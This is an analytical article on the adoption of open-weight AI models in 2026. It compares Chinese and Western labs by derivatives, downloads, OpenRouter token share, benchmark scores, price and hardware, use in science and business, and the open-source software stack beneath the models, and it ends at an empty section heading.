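The lowest figure comes from Hugging Face's spring report, which counts models built on Qwen as a base. The same report gives over 200,000 when every model with a Qwen tag is included. By August the stricter count had reached 151,448. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as saying this was 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives arriving every day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of the autumn edition, puts the number above 170,000 at the end of November, which is roughly consistent with that pace. The figure of more than 300,000 comes from an Alibaba statement reported by Fortune (2026). CCPIT, China's trade promotion council,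 gives both that figure and the 151,448 "on Hugging Face alone", so Alibaba is presumably counting other sites as well.

Many derivatives involve no new training. A popular kind is a conversion to GGUF, a file format that lets people run the model on a laptop. The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Alibaba's Qwen team made only 54. If the total of 151,448 derivatives includes all of these, they make up nearly a fifth of it. A conversion shows that somebody wanted to run the model at home, but it takes much less effort than fine-tuning the model on new data.

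Lambert and Brand exclude these conversions and any derivative with five downloads or fewer. They found that 70 percent of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Chinese models, including 69 percent based on Qwen. All other Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, together supplied the base for about one new derivative in a hundred.

Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* lists 6,000 derivatives for DeepSeek, against 27,000 for Llama and 113,000 for Qwen. DeepSeek's share is tiny for such a famous lab, but most of its models are too big for an individual to retrain, and people who want to fine-tune a model generally pick one that fits on their hardware.

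The 70 percent may also be a high point, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that same month and a new family always brings a burst of derivatives. Between May 2025 and March 2026, Qwen's share did not fall below about 40 percent, while Llama and Google's Gemma each held roughly 10 percent with few new releases. The filters also don't catch everything. Lambert and Brand's chart shows a spike for Qwen in June 2024 that they attribute mostly to spam.

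### Token share on OpenRouter

Counts of downloads and derivatives leave out people who use a model through a host, but OpenRouter's data include them. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. By January 2026, Chinese models' share of the tokens processed by open models on OpenRouter had passed 70 percent.

OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for only the ten most used open models each month. This favors a lab with one popular model over a lab whose users are spread across a dozen, which may not appear at all. Llama's recorded share fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero in August, when no Llama model made the top ten, though some people were surely still using Llama.

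The ranking also changes fast. DeepSeek processed 75.6 percent of these tokens in June 2025 and 31.1 percent in January 2026. Xiaomi, better known for phones, had barely appeared in the download counts, but it released a model called MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and had 27.2 percent of the tokens a month later. Programmers on OpenRouter can usually change models by editing one line of code, so a company can easily lose its share.

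Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because they found that its users and choice of models were too limited, and that it favoured models not sold through an API elsewhere. That would help Chinese labs, since a Western company that already has an account with Google or Amazon has less need of OpenRouter. Lambert and Brand use the data to check download counts, and the check is fairly convincing because the two measures have different flaws. For example, test software that pulls a tiny model thousands of times inflates its download count but doesn't generate tokens on OpenRouter. Both measures still put China far ahead by January 2026.

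More recently, the Chinese lead on OpenRouter has extended to closed models. According to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, the six most popular models on the service in the summer of 2026 all came from Chinese organisations, including Tencent, Xiaomi and DeepSeek. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came seventh. The ranking covers traffic on only one service, and Anthropic also sells directly to customers whose requests don't go through OpenRouter.

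### Adjusting for size

A model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, just because more people can run it. To compare models more fairly, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM:

RAM(m,t) = D(m,t) / C10(b,t)

D(m,t) is the number of downloads that model m has t days after its release. C10(b,t) is the tenth-highest download count among the leading models in the same size class b, each measured at the same age. A score of 1 means the model has as many downloads as the tenth-place model had at that age. Lambert and Brand use tenth place instead of an average because one extremely popular model can pull an average far above what a successful model normally gets.

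OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B are almost the same size. Sixty days after release, gpt-oss-120b had 6.5 million downloads and the Qwen model had 3.2 million. The tenth-ranked model in their class had about 475,000 at the same age.

RAM(gpt-oss-120b, 60) = 6,500,000 / 475,000 ≈ 13.7

RAM(Qwen3.5-122B, 60) = 3,200,000 / 475,000 ≈ 6.7

Both models were big successes, and OpenAI's did about twice as well. The metric divides a model's downloads by those of the tenth-place model in its size class, so it helps compare models across classes but adds nothing to plain download counts within one. Qwen3.5-4B, a far smaller model, had 6.3 million downloads after 60 days, almost exactly as many as gpt-oss-120b. It scored only 4.1 because the tenth-place model among those with 1 to 5 billion weights had about 1.5 million.

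NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, also with about 120 billion weights, scored 19.4 after two weeks. DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 never reached 1 in their first 90 days. Lambert and Brand take this as a sign that American models remain relatively popular. The pattern fits the table of size classes and suggests that developers have no particular aversion to American open models and adopt good ones quickly.

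A high score can mean weak competition. In the 100–250 billion parameter class, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, while the runner-up, an old Mistral model, had 6.1 million. The best-known models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are larger and compete in the class above, where tenth place is harder to reach. GLM-5 scored 20.2 in that class after 30 days, as high as any OpenAI model.

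RAM also inherits all the faults of the download count. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, for a score of 0.59. Less than three months later it had 16 million. Perhaps many people discovered it late, or perhaps a few companies set up servers that fetch it constantly, but the score can't distinguish between these cases.

Scores from different months also cannot be compared directly, because Lambert and Brand update the reference models every quarter. GLM-5 had 362,000 downloads after a week and scored 5.9. In September 2026, its successor GLM-5.3 had about 410,000 after a week but scored only 3.4 on Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. If both belong to the largest size class, the tenth-place model's downloads had roughly doubled in the meantime, from 61,000 to 121,000.

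### Who releases the most

Counts of new models measure what labs supply, and they rank labs differently from the other measures. Chinese companies released far more models after DeepSeek's R1. Hugging Face reports that Baidu published nothing on its platform in 2024 and over 100 models in 2025, and that ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as many as the year before.

In the first seven months of 2026, the American chipmakers AMD and NVIDIA published the most new models, with over 200 each. According to 华尔街见闻, many of these are versions of models tuned to run well on the company's own chips, released partly to advertise the hardware. AMD uploaded many conversions of very large models in that period but released no original base model with more than 100 billion weights.

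The largest original models came mostly from China. Each month from January to July, the biggest Chinese release had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. In five of those months, no original American release reached 130 billion. The American models that exceeded that size were NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, from the startup Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion.

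Most of the American releases above 100 billion weights were fine-tuned, compressed or chip-specific versions of Chinese models. These count as American if uploads are sorted by the uploader's headquarters, but as Chinese if derivatives are sorted by base model. The second method seems closer to what people want to know in this case, since the expensive part of the work happened in China.

Release counts are a very poor measure of use. The site grew from 2.43 million public models to 2.96 million in those seven months, but 85.6 percent of all models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 percent of models account for 99.2 percent of downloads.

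Hugging Face says in its spring report that the top 200 models account for 49.6 percent of downloads, but this is probably a mistake. In the paper by Longpre and colleagues, 49.6 percent is the combined share of downloads for 2,875 models, which they selected by taking the top 200 for each of 265 weeks.

The models people like most barely overlap with the most downloaded ones, whose downloads are largely automated. The AI Wire reports that only one model ranks in the top 25 for both likes and downloads. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B collected more than 13,000 likes in its first month, the fastest rise in the site's history, according to 凤凰网. People who like a model have at least heard of it, though many may never run it.

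### One Chinese company, and Europe's lost lead

Qwen accounts for 942 million, or 82 percent, of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models in Lambert and Brand's count. Without Qwen, the Chinese total would be roughly 210 million, less than a third of the American total and less than half of Llama's 476 million. American downloads are also concentrated, with Llama making up about two-thirds, but no single American company now plays as central a role among American developers as Alibaba, which develops Qwen, plays among Chinese ones.

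Alibaba itself claims even more downloads. Fortune reported in August 2026 that the company's open models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, while Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta so far that year. At Qwen's February pace in Lambert and Brand's data, six months of downloads would total a little over 900 million. Alibaba's figure probably includes types of model that Lambert and Brand leave out, and possibly downloads from other sites.

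China's lead in downloads and derivatives is mostly Alibaba's, and it comes mainly from small models. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights had as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The lead is therefore vulnerable to a change of policy at one company. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed will barely affect these statistics, though, because hardly any of the downloads came from models that size. Among models with more than 250 billion weights, DeepSeek leads with 47 percent of downloads, and on OpenRouter the Chinese share is spread over several labs.

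European labs have already gained and lost the lead in open models. In late 2023 the most popular open language models came from Mistral in Paris, which released Mistral 7B and then Mixtral, and 58 percent of new derivatives were built on European models in January 2024. Meta's Llama 3 took the lead that year, and by February 2026 the European share had fallen to 4 percent. Downloads of European models still grew, from 65 million to 163 million in the year to March 2026. DeepSeek overtook Mistral's entire catalogue in January 2026.

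Mistral was the most common base for derivatives for only a few months, and Llama for about a year. Qwen has now held that position for longer than either, though Alibaba has had to release a new generation every few months to keep it. Hugging Face finds that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average.

Lambert and Brand's European total includes only Mistral's models and Hugging Face's own SmolLM models. It leaves out image generators, which have been Europe's other strength. Longpre's all-time count includes image generators, and there Britain, Germany and France together have 12.1 percent of downloads, nearly twice China's share. For models created in the last year of that study, their combined share is 5 percent.

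## How useful the open models are

A model's usefulness depends on how well it does a particular person's work, what it costs them, whether it runs on machines they can get, and, for some users, whether they can train it further on their own data. Download counts don't measure this. The strongest open model is Chinese, and it is well ahead of any Western open model but well behind the best closed American models.

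### Scores in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one Intelligence Index. The closed models' scores below date from 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index. The open models' scores, sizes and prices come from the company's *开放权重模型比较* (Comparison of Open-Weight Models), as listed in mid-November. Each price blends the charges for input and output text.

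| Model | Lab's base | Score | Weights | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | US, closed | 58 | Undisclosed | |
| GPT-6 Astra | US, closed | 57 | Undisclosed | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | US, closed | 55 | Undisclosed | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 | 2.8 trillion | $1.54 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 33 | 552 billion | $0.18 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 32 | 753 billion | $0.90 |
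| Inkling 2 Small | US | 31 | 594 billion | $0.18 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 | 1.1 trillion | $0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | China | 20 | 27 billion | $0.47 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | US | 14 | 120 billion | $0.13 |

Much of China's lead over America at the top comes from one model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot put its weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Without that model, the best American open model would be two points behind the best Chinese one. Five Chinese labs have an open model that scores 30 or more, but only one American lab does: Thinking Machines Lab, which makes Inkling.

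The closed labs' models have improved since October. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, so Kimi is now at least 12 points behind the leader.

Four days before version 5 came out, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Kimi scored 55 on the old version, two points above GPT-6 Astra and three below Opus 5.5. On version 5, Kimi is 11 points below GPT-6 Astra.

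Open labs may have tuned their models to public tests. Questions or answers are now private for 60 percent of the index, so labs can't train on them, deliberately or by accident. But the new tests are also harder, which widens the gaps between all models' scores. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings used to differ by 10 points and now differ by 20, an increase that memorised questions don't explain.

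Still, harder tests can't fully explain why Kimi fell behind a model it had just beaten. Either Kimi does worse on private questions, or the new tests happen to cover its weak subjects. On a new set of scientific research tasks, for example, it scored 34 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

### How many months behind?

Points on an index mean little to most people, so analysts often convert the gap into months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a simple formula:

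gap = D − T

D is the open model's release date, and T is the date a closed model first scored at least as high. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an older version of the Intelligence Index. The gap was 3.4 months, measured from when GPT-5.4 reached that level. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 by June, but this doesn't affect the gap.

The formula also measures each open model on the day it comes out. If no better open model appears for the next three months, people who rely on open models will be more than six months behind by then.

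Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 the group put the open models' average lag at three months, or about 7 points on the index. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points.

The four months and the 8 points don't fit together very well. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace:

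8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Epoch also compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Tech Jack Solutions gives Epoch's 90 percent interval for the gap as 7 to 11 points, which would be six to nine months at the same pace. So four months is probably somewhat low.

Estimates for individual models are much less certain. Epoch scores Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, at 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6.

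More recent estimates cover narrower skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. Britain's AI safety institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A lag of four to seven months fits most of this evidence, though a somewhat longer one is possible. The lag behind the strongest models in existence is longer because closed labs don't release some of them, but this doesn't affect customers choosing between products.

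Around June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a trend line on one benchmark and projected that the gap would close around 3 December. The author doubted the result and repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks. The projected date has now passed, and the gap remains.

### Price and hardware

The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens from Moonshot, as Willison notes. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores nine points higher. Someone who only wants good answers through a paid service has little reason to choose Kimi over Sol. Kimi makes more sense for someone who wants to retrain the model or be sure that nobody can withdraw it.

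The large savings come from using models a tier below the best. In the summer of 2026, The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task on an index of business work, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.03. Fable 5 scored 12 points higher.

Token prices can mislead because some models produce far more tokens than others to finish the same task. The Decoder reports that Inkling Small, an earlier model from Thinking Machines, averages 24,000 output tokens per task, while DeepSeek V4 Flash averages 45,000. At equal token prices, DeepSeek's output would cost nearly twice as much per task.

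Closed labs also compete on price by letting customers lower a model's effort setting. At its lowest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.98 per task instead of $10.04. It then scores 35, still higher than any open model except Kimi.

A larger model can cost less to use than a smaller one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a mixture-of-experts model, costs less per token than Qwen3.8-27B despite being 20 times its size, probably because each token goes through only 16 billion of DeepSeek's weights but all 27 billion of Qwen's. People who run a model themselves still need enough memory to hold all of it.

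Moonshot released Kimi K3 in a format that takes about four bits, or half a byte, per weight, according to SemiAnalysis. If K3.1 Pro uses the same format, its 2.8 trillion weights take up at least 1.4 terabytes. The weights alone would fill ten H200s, NVIDIA data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, though a company would more likely use sixteen, in two standard servers.

Enthusiasts can run even very large models on desktop computers. Willison recounts that in November 2025 a developer ran Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights, on two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The file took up 658 gigabytes, and the model produced about 15 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one patient user but much too slow for an office to share.

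A compressed version of Google's Gemma 4 12B takes up 6.7 gigabytes and fits on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Towards AI's *TAI #208*. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from at most a year earlier.

### A worked choice

Suppose an insurance company wants a model to read claims and draft replies. It handles 20,000 claims a month at 50,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens a month. It is considering a closed service, a hosted Chinese model and a smaller American model that the company could run itself.

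The table assumes that GPT-6.1 Sol's blended price equals Kimi's, since their list prices match. It also assumes that the open models take half a byte per weight and that an H200 costs $3 an hour to rent.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 55 | 33 | 14 |
| Monthly cost through a host | $1,540 | $180 | $130 |
| Memory for the weights | Not available | 276 GB | 60 GB |
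| Chips needed, with room to work | Not available | 4 | 1 |
| Monthly cost of renting the chips | Not available | $8,640 | $2,160 |

At this volume, renting chips costs far more than paying a host. The $2,160 for Nemotron's single chip would buy more than 16 billion tokens from a host, 16 times what the company needs. The company would rent chips mainly to avoid sending customers' claims to an AI host.

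Mistakes matter more than any of these prices. If an employee on $60 an hour needs ten minutes to fix a bad draft, each one costs $10. DeepSeek costs $1,360 a month less than Sol, enough to cover fixing 136 extra bad drafts, or about 0.7 percent of the claims. If DeepSeek produces more extra bad drafts than that, it costs more than Sol overall.

The index can't settle this, because most insurance claims are much easier than its tasks, and both models might handle nearly all of them. The company would have to test both models on its own past claims, and it would need several thousand to detect a difference as small as 0.7 percent.

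A company that wants a capable American open model can use Inkling 2 Small, which costs the same $180 as DeepSeek and scores only two points lower.

### What scientists use

Scientists' choices of models are easier to study than companies' because scientists name the models in their papers. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text papers for the names of language models. Finding a name doesn't prove that a paper used the model, since "Llama" can mean an animal and many papers mention GPT without using it.

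Dunivin therefore trained three small language models to sort the mentions. The first checked whether an ambiguous name referred to an AI model, and the second checked whether the researchers had used the model in their work. The third removed disclosures that AI had helped with tasks like preparing the manuscript. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled most of the training examples for the first two, after Dunivin compared its labels with 150 made by hand. The second small model's labels matched DeepSeek's 89 percent of the time. The sorting left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

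Forty percent of the papers used one family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, and the rest used several. Dunivin separates the two groups because a paper that compares many models will include popular ones whether or not the researchers like them, so papers that use only one family are better evidence of what researchers prefer. These are the shares of papers from the first half of 2026 that used each family.

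| Family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (mostly closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

In 2023, GPT accounted for 80.9 percent of the papers that used a single model family. Among the open-weight choices in that group, Qwen now accounts for 49.9 percent, and all Chinese families, including Qwen, for 60.5 percent. Llama's and Mistral's shares fell between 2025 and 2026.

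Dunivin infers that scientists aren't choosing models for openness itself. After adjusting for date and field, papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution had a 37.1 percent chance of using a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2 percent for papers with no visible link to China. For other open models, the chances were 15.0 and 18.5 percent. If Chinese institutions simply valued openness more, we would expect their researchers to use Llama and Gemma more than other researchers do, but they don't.

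This is good evidence about the difference between Chinese institutions and the rest, but weaker evidence about what individual scientists want, because someone who insists on open weights and picks the best available model may well end up with Qwen. OpenAI also doesn't offer its services in mainland China, which gives researchers there a practical reason to use other models. Dunivin acknowledges that motives can't be inferred from the data.

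In the same figures, scientists with no visible link to China still chose other open models twice as often as Chinese ones. But the adjusted figures leave out many papers. Even after Dunivin searched authors' profiles, only about 40 percent of the single-family Qwen papers from 2026 had a known country for a first or last author. Published papers also lag behind practice by months, so Kimi and gpt-oss are probably more popular in laboratories now than in the table.

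### What businesses use

American companies still buy most of their AI from closed labs. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports spending data from Ramp, a corporate card provider. Among Ramp's customers that pay for AI, the share paying a platform that serves open models rose from 4.5 percent in January 2026 to 6.1 percent in July. Anthropic's share in July was 43.5 percent and OpenAI's was 39.7 percent, and both were still growing.

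The 6.1 percent covers Western models such as Llama as well as Chinese ones, because these platforms serve both. It misses companies that run models on their own machines or use them through a general cloud provider. The share of businesses using open models is therefore higher than Ramp's figure, and nobody has a good count of how many use Chinese ones.

Several companies have said publicly which Chinese model they started from. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen into a system called Snowdon, then built its Thomson-1 model on that to take over document-review tasks that previously ran on Claude. Harvey, a legal software company whose investors include OpenAI, trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, fine-tuned its Composer model from a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state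 of open models*.

The disclosures by Thomson Reuters and Harvey are believable because a company has little reason to claim falsely that its product is built on a Chinese model. Harvey's claim that Tenet beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks calls for more caution, since Harvey is selling Tenet. Even if the claim is right, the result reflects Harvey's training as much as the quality of Kimi K3, because Harvey also reports that Tenet beat the original K3. The Thomson Reuters case is better evidence that an open model can be good enough, because the company is moving real work away from a closed one.

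Fable 5 accounted for only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, takes this as a sign that many companies won't pay extra for the strongest model when a cheaper one is good enough. Open models could meet that demand, but so far customers have mostly chosen cheaper models from the same closed labs.

### American models built on Chinese weights

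Most of the large American open releases that Hugging Face counted in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese models, but this is weak evidence of what American labs can build. Converting a model for a certain chip takes much less work than training one, and a chipmaker can publish dozens of conversions in a month.

The finding also leaves out products whose makers never publish the weights, such as Composer, which runs on weights from a Chinese lab. Hugging Face's count therefore understates both how much American labs build themselves and how much American companies depend on Chinese models.

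Inkling is harder to classify as American or Chinese. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, trained the model itself but used data generated by existing open models in the last phase of training, including Kimi K2.5 from Beijing-based Moonshot.

This kind of dependence is mild. If Moonshot stopped releasing weights, Harvey and Thinking Machines would be affected only when they wanted a better model to start from.

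### Scores and real work

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue that open models have only recently become useful for serious work. They say nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for anything economically valuable, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but the coding tests in the new Intelligence Index give some support to the claim about newer models.

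In FrontierCode 2.0, models make changes to real software projects, and an attempt succeeds only if the project's maintainer would accept the change. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 46 percent of the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best of the open models, 28 percent. The DeepSeek model can therefore do a good deal of real programming, but a company would have to discard or fix most of its attempts.

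DeepSeek beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on this test, although Kimi is 13 points ahead on the overall index and costs over eight times as much per token. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, Kimi scored 67 percent and came first among all models, open and closed. The two models placed in opposite orders on two coding tests, so an overall score is a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job.

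Western open models can be the better choice when size or speed matters. When Inkling Small came out in July 2026 with 276 billion weights, no open model of the same size or smaller had a higher score. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores only 14 on the new index, but produces about 300 tokens a second, compared with 177 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 31 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. For a program that sorts incoming emails or answers a caller aloud, that speed may matter more than skill at research-level physics.

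The advantage doesn't hold at every size. Qwen3.8-27B has less than a quarter of Nemotron's weights but scores six points higher. It also scores two points higher than Beam 1.0, a model with 501 billion weights from the American startup Reflection. But Thinking Machines matched Qwen's score of 20 in November with Inkling 2 Mini, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

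## The Western open-source software beneath the models

Kimi K3's weights come from a Beijing startup, but most of the software that runs them began in the United States. Much of that software is also more open than the model. PyTorch and vLLM, two of the main programs, come with all their source code and with licences that let anyone change and sell them. Skeptics of the Chinese lead can therefore argue that the West is still ahead on openness once you count software. Their argument is weaker because CUDA, the NVIDIA software that gives its maker the most control over users, is closed, while the open tools give their makers little control.

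### One question to Kimi K3

Suppose a company in Berlin rents a server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips and wants K3 to answer its employees' questions. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a single command that starts the model. vLLM is a serving program, which keeps a model loaded and handles many people's requests at once.

vLLM first fetches the weights from Hugging Face, in a file format called Safetensors. PyTorch's older format could hide a program that ran as soon as someone opened the file. Safetensors files hold only numbers and their labels, so they can't do this. The same command does let the server run Python code that Moonshot publishes with the weights, however, so the company still has to trust Moonshot to some extent.

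When an employee types a question, vLLM splits it into tokens and groups it with other requests so that the chips can work on them together. It also keeps intermediate results from every earlier token in memory, so the chips don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. Earlier programs reserved one long stretch of memory per request and left much of it empty. vLLM assigns memory in small pages, as an operating system does, and so fits in more requests. *The Community Stories of vLLM and SGLang* (2025), published by Ant Open Source, part of the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, reports that vLLM could process up to 30 times as much text as a server based on Hugging Face's library.

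The model is a long series of matrix multiplications and other operations, which vLLM expresses in PyTorch. Each operation needs a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip. Programmers write kernels for NVIDIA's chips in CUDA or in Triton, a language from OpenAI that relies on NVIDIA's software. CUDA and the driver load the kernels onto the chips, which do the arithmetic and produce one token of the answer. The process then repeats for the next token.

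| Layer | Here | Original maker | Open? | Who governs it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Public files on a mostly closed platform | Hugging Face |
| File format | Safetensors | Hugging Face | Yes | PyTorch Foundation |
| Serving software | vLLM | Researchers at UC Berkeley | Yes | PyTorch Foundation |
| Framework | PyTorch | Meta | Yes | PyTorch Foundation |
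| Chip programming platform | CUDA | NVIDIA | No | NVIDIA |
| Driver | NVIDIA's driver | NVIDIA | In part | NVIDIA |
| Chip | B300 | NVIDIA | No | NVIDIA |

The layers also change together. According to vLLM's release notes, the release that added support for K3 also moved to new versions of PyTorch and Triton. A company that wants to run the newest Chinese model often has to update the Western software beneath it.

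Some of the code in this software is Chinese, though. 69 of K3's 93 attention layers use KDA, a design from Moonshot, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). A KDA layer condenses the conversation so far into a fixed-size block of numbers and overwrites that block at each new token. When two requests begin with the same text, vLLM normally reuses its results for the shared part, but KDA has already overwritten them. Moonshot wrote code to handle this and contributed it to vLLM before K3's weights came out, as vLLM (2026) reported.

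K3's other 24 attention layers use a memory-saving design that DeepSeek published in 2024. vLLM can also run K3 with DeepGEMM, a DeepSeek library for multiplying matrices. The Berlin company's server may therefore be running code from two Chinese labs inside vLLM, which began in California.

### CUDA, the closed layer

NVIDIA released CUDA in 2007. Anyone can download it for free, but NVIDIA keeps most of the source code private, so nobody can take a copy and develop it independently. In 2024 NVIDIA banned translation layers, which let finished CUDA programs run on other companies' chips, according to 3DTested's *Huawei is making its Ascend AI GPU software toolkit open-source*.

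Rival chipmakers also benefit from CUDA code. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) studied 7,681 changes to llama.cpp, an open program that runs models on personal computers. About 800 of the changes concerned its CUDA code, nearly twice as many as for Apple's chips and six times as many as for Huawei's. AMD and the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads mostly reuse this CUDA code. They add short files that replace each CUDA function with their own equivalent when someone compiles the program.

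The llama.cpp team and other contributors maintain most of the project's CUDA code, and the most active of them is a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. NVIDIA did little of the work. Developers write for CUDA first because so many users have NVIDIA chips.

The Berlin company could avoid CUDA by renting eight of AMD's MI355X chips, which come with AMD's largely open ROCm software. The AMD team reported on vLLM's *All Posts* page that these chips matched the B300's output per chip on one test with K3. The company would find it harder to avoid American chips. vLLM's setup recipe for Moonshot AI's K3 lists only NVIDIA and AMD hardware as verified. Hugging Face finds that most open models are optimised for NVIDIA's chips, though Chinese labs increasingly support Chinese ones too.

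### From Theano to vLLM

Researchers at the Université de Montréal began Theano in 2007. A user wrote a formula, and Theano worked out the derivatives, which a training algorithm needs to adjust the weights. It could then run the calculation on a graphics chip. Yangqing Jia, a doctoral student from China at UC Berkeley, created Caffe in 2013, and it became popular for image recognition. Google released TensorFlow in November 2015.

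TensorFlow at first required users to lay out an entire calculation before running any of it, which made mistakes hard to find. PyTorch, which Facebook (now Meta) released in January 2017, ran each line of code immediately, as the Japanese framework Chainer already did. Researchers preferred this, and the Montréal group announced the end of Theano's development later that year. By 2024 more than 70 percent of AI research code used PyTorch, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *2024 Year in Review* (2024).

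Hugging Face owes much of its position to PyTorch. In 2018 it published a PyTorch version of Google's BERT, and this code grew into the Transformers library, which lets people load very different models with the same few commands. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the company's repository started in 2019 to distribute PyTorch versions of BERT and GPT-2.

In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that looks after open-source projects. BigDATAwire's *Meta Transitions PyTorch to the Linux Foundation* lists the new PyTorch Foundation's founding members as Meta, AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, none of which is Chinese.

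After Meta released Llama in early 2023, people needed better software for running language models. Meta's own code required NVIDIA chips. In March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, which ran Llama on an ordinary processor. This worked because a computer generating text for one person spends most of its time reading weights from memory, so a fast graphics chip helps less than one might expect. Gerganov also stored each weight in as little as four bits, which let a model with 7 billion weights fit in a normal computer's memory.

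Berkeley researchers released vLLM that June, and its main rival, SGLang, came out about six months later. Woosuk Kwon, who started vLLM, and Lianmin Zheng, who started SGLang, both studied under the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica. vLLM joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2025. In February 2026 Gerganov and the core llama.cpp team became employees of Hugging Face.

### Research that both sides use

Nearly all the models in this comparison are based on the transformer, a neural network that processes each word by weighing its relation to other words in the text. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by Vaswani and colleagues at Google, introduced the design. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama then described a specific version of it in enough detail for others to copy.

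Chinese labs copied Llama's architecture. Alibaba's report on the first Qwen models describes them as following Llama's approach, and DeepSeek's first general language model used most of Llama's design. 01.AI used the same architecture for its Yi models but renamed two components. After an outside developer pointed this out in November 2023, the company agreed to restore the original names.

Llama itself uses a Chinese method to keep track of word order. The method, which Jianlin Su and colleagues at the Shenzhen company Zhuiyi published in 2021, rotates the numbers that represent each word. More recently, Mistral gave its Large 3 model almost the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. Published research is a poor basis for saying which side depends on the other, because each has built on the other's work several times.

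### China's own tools

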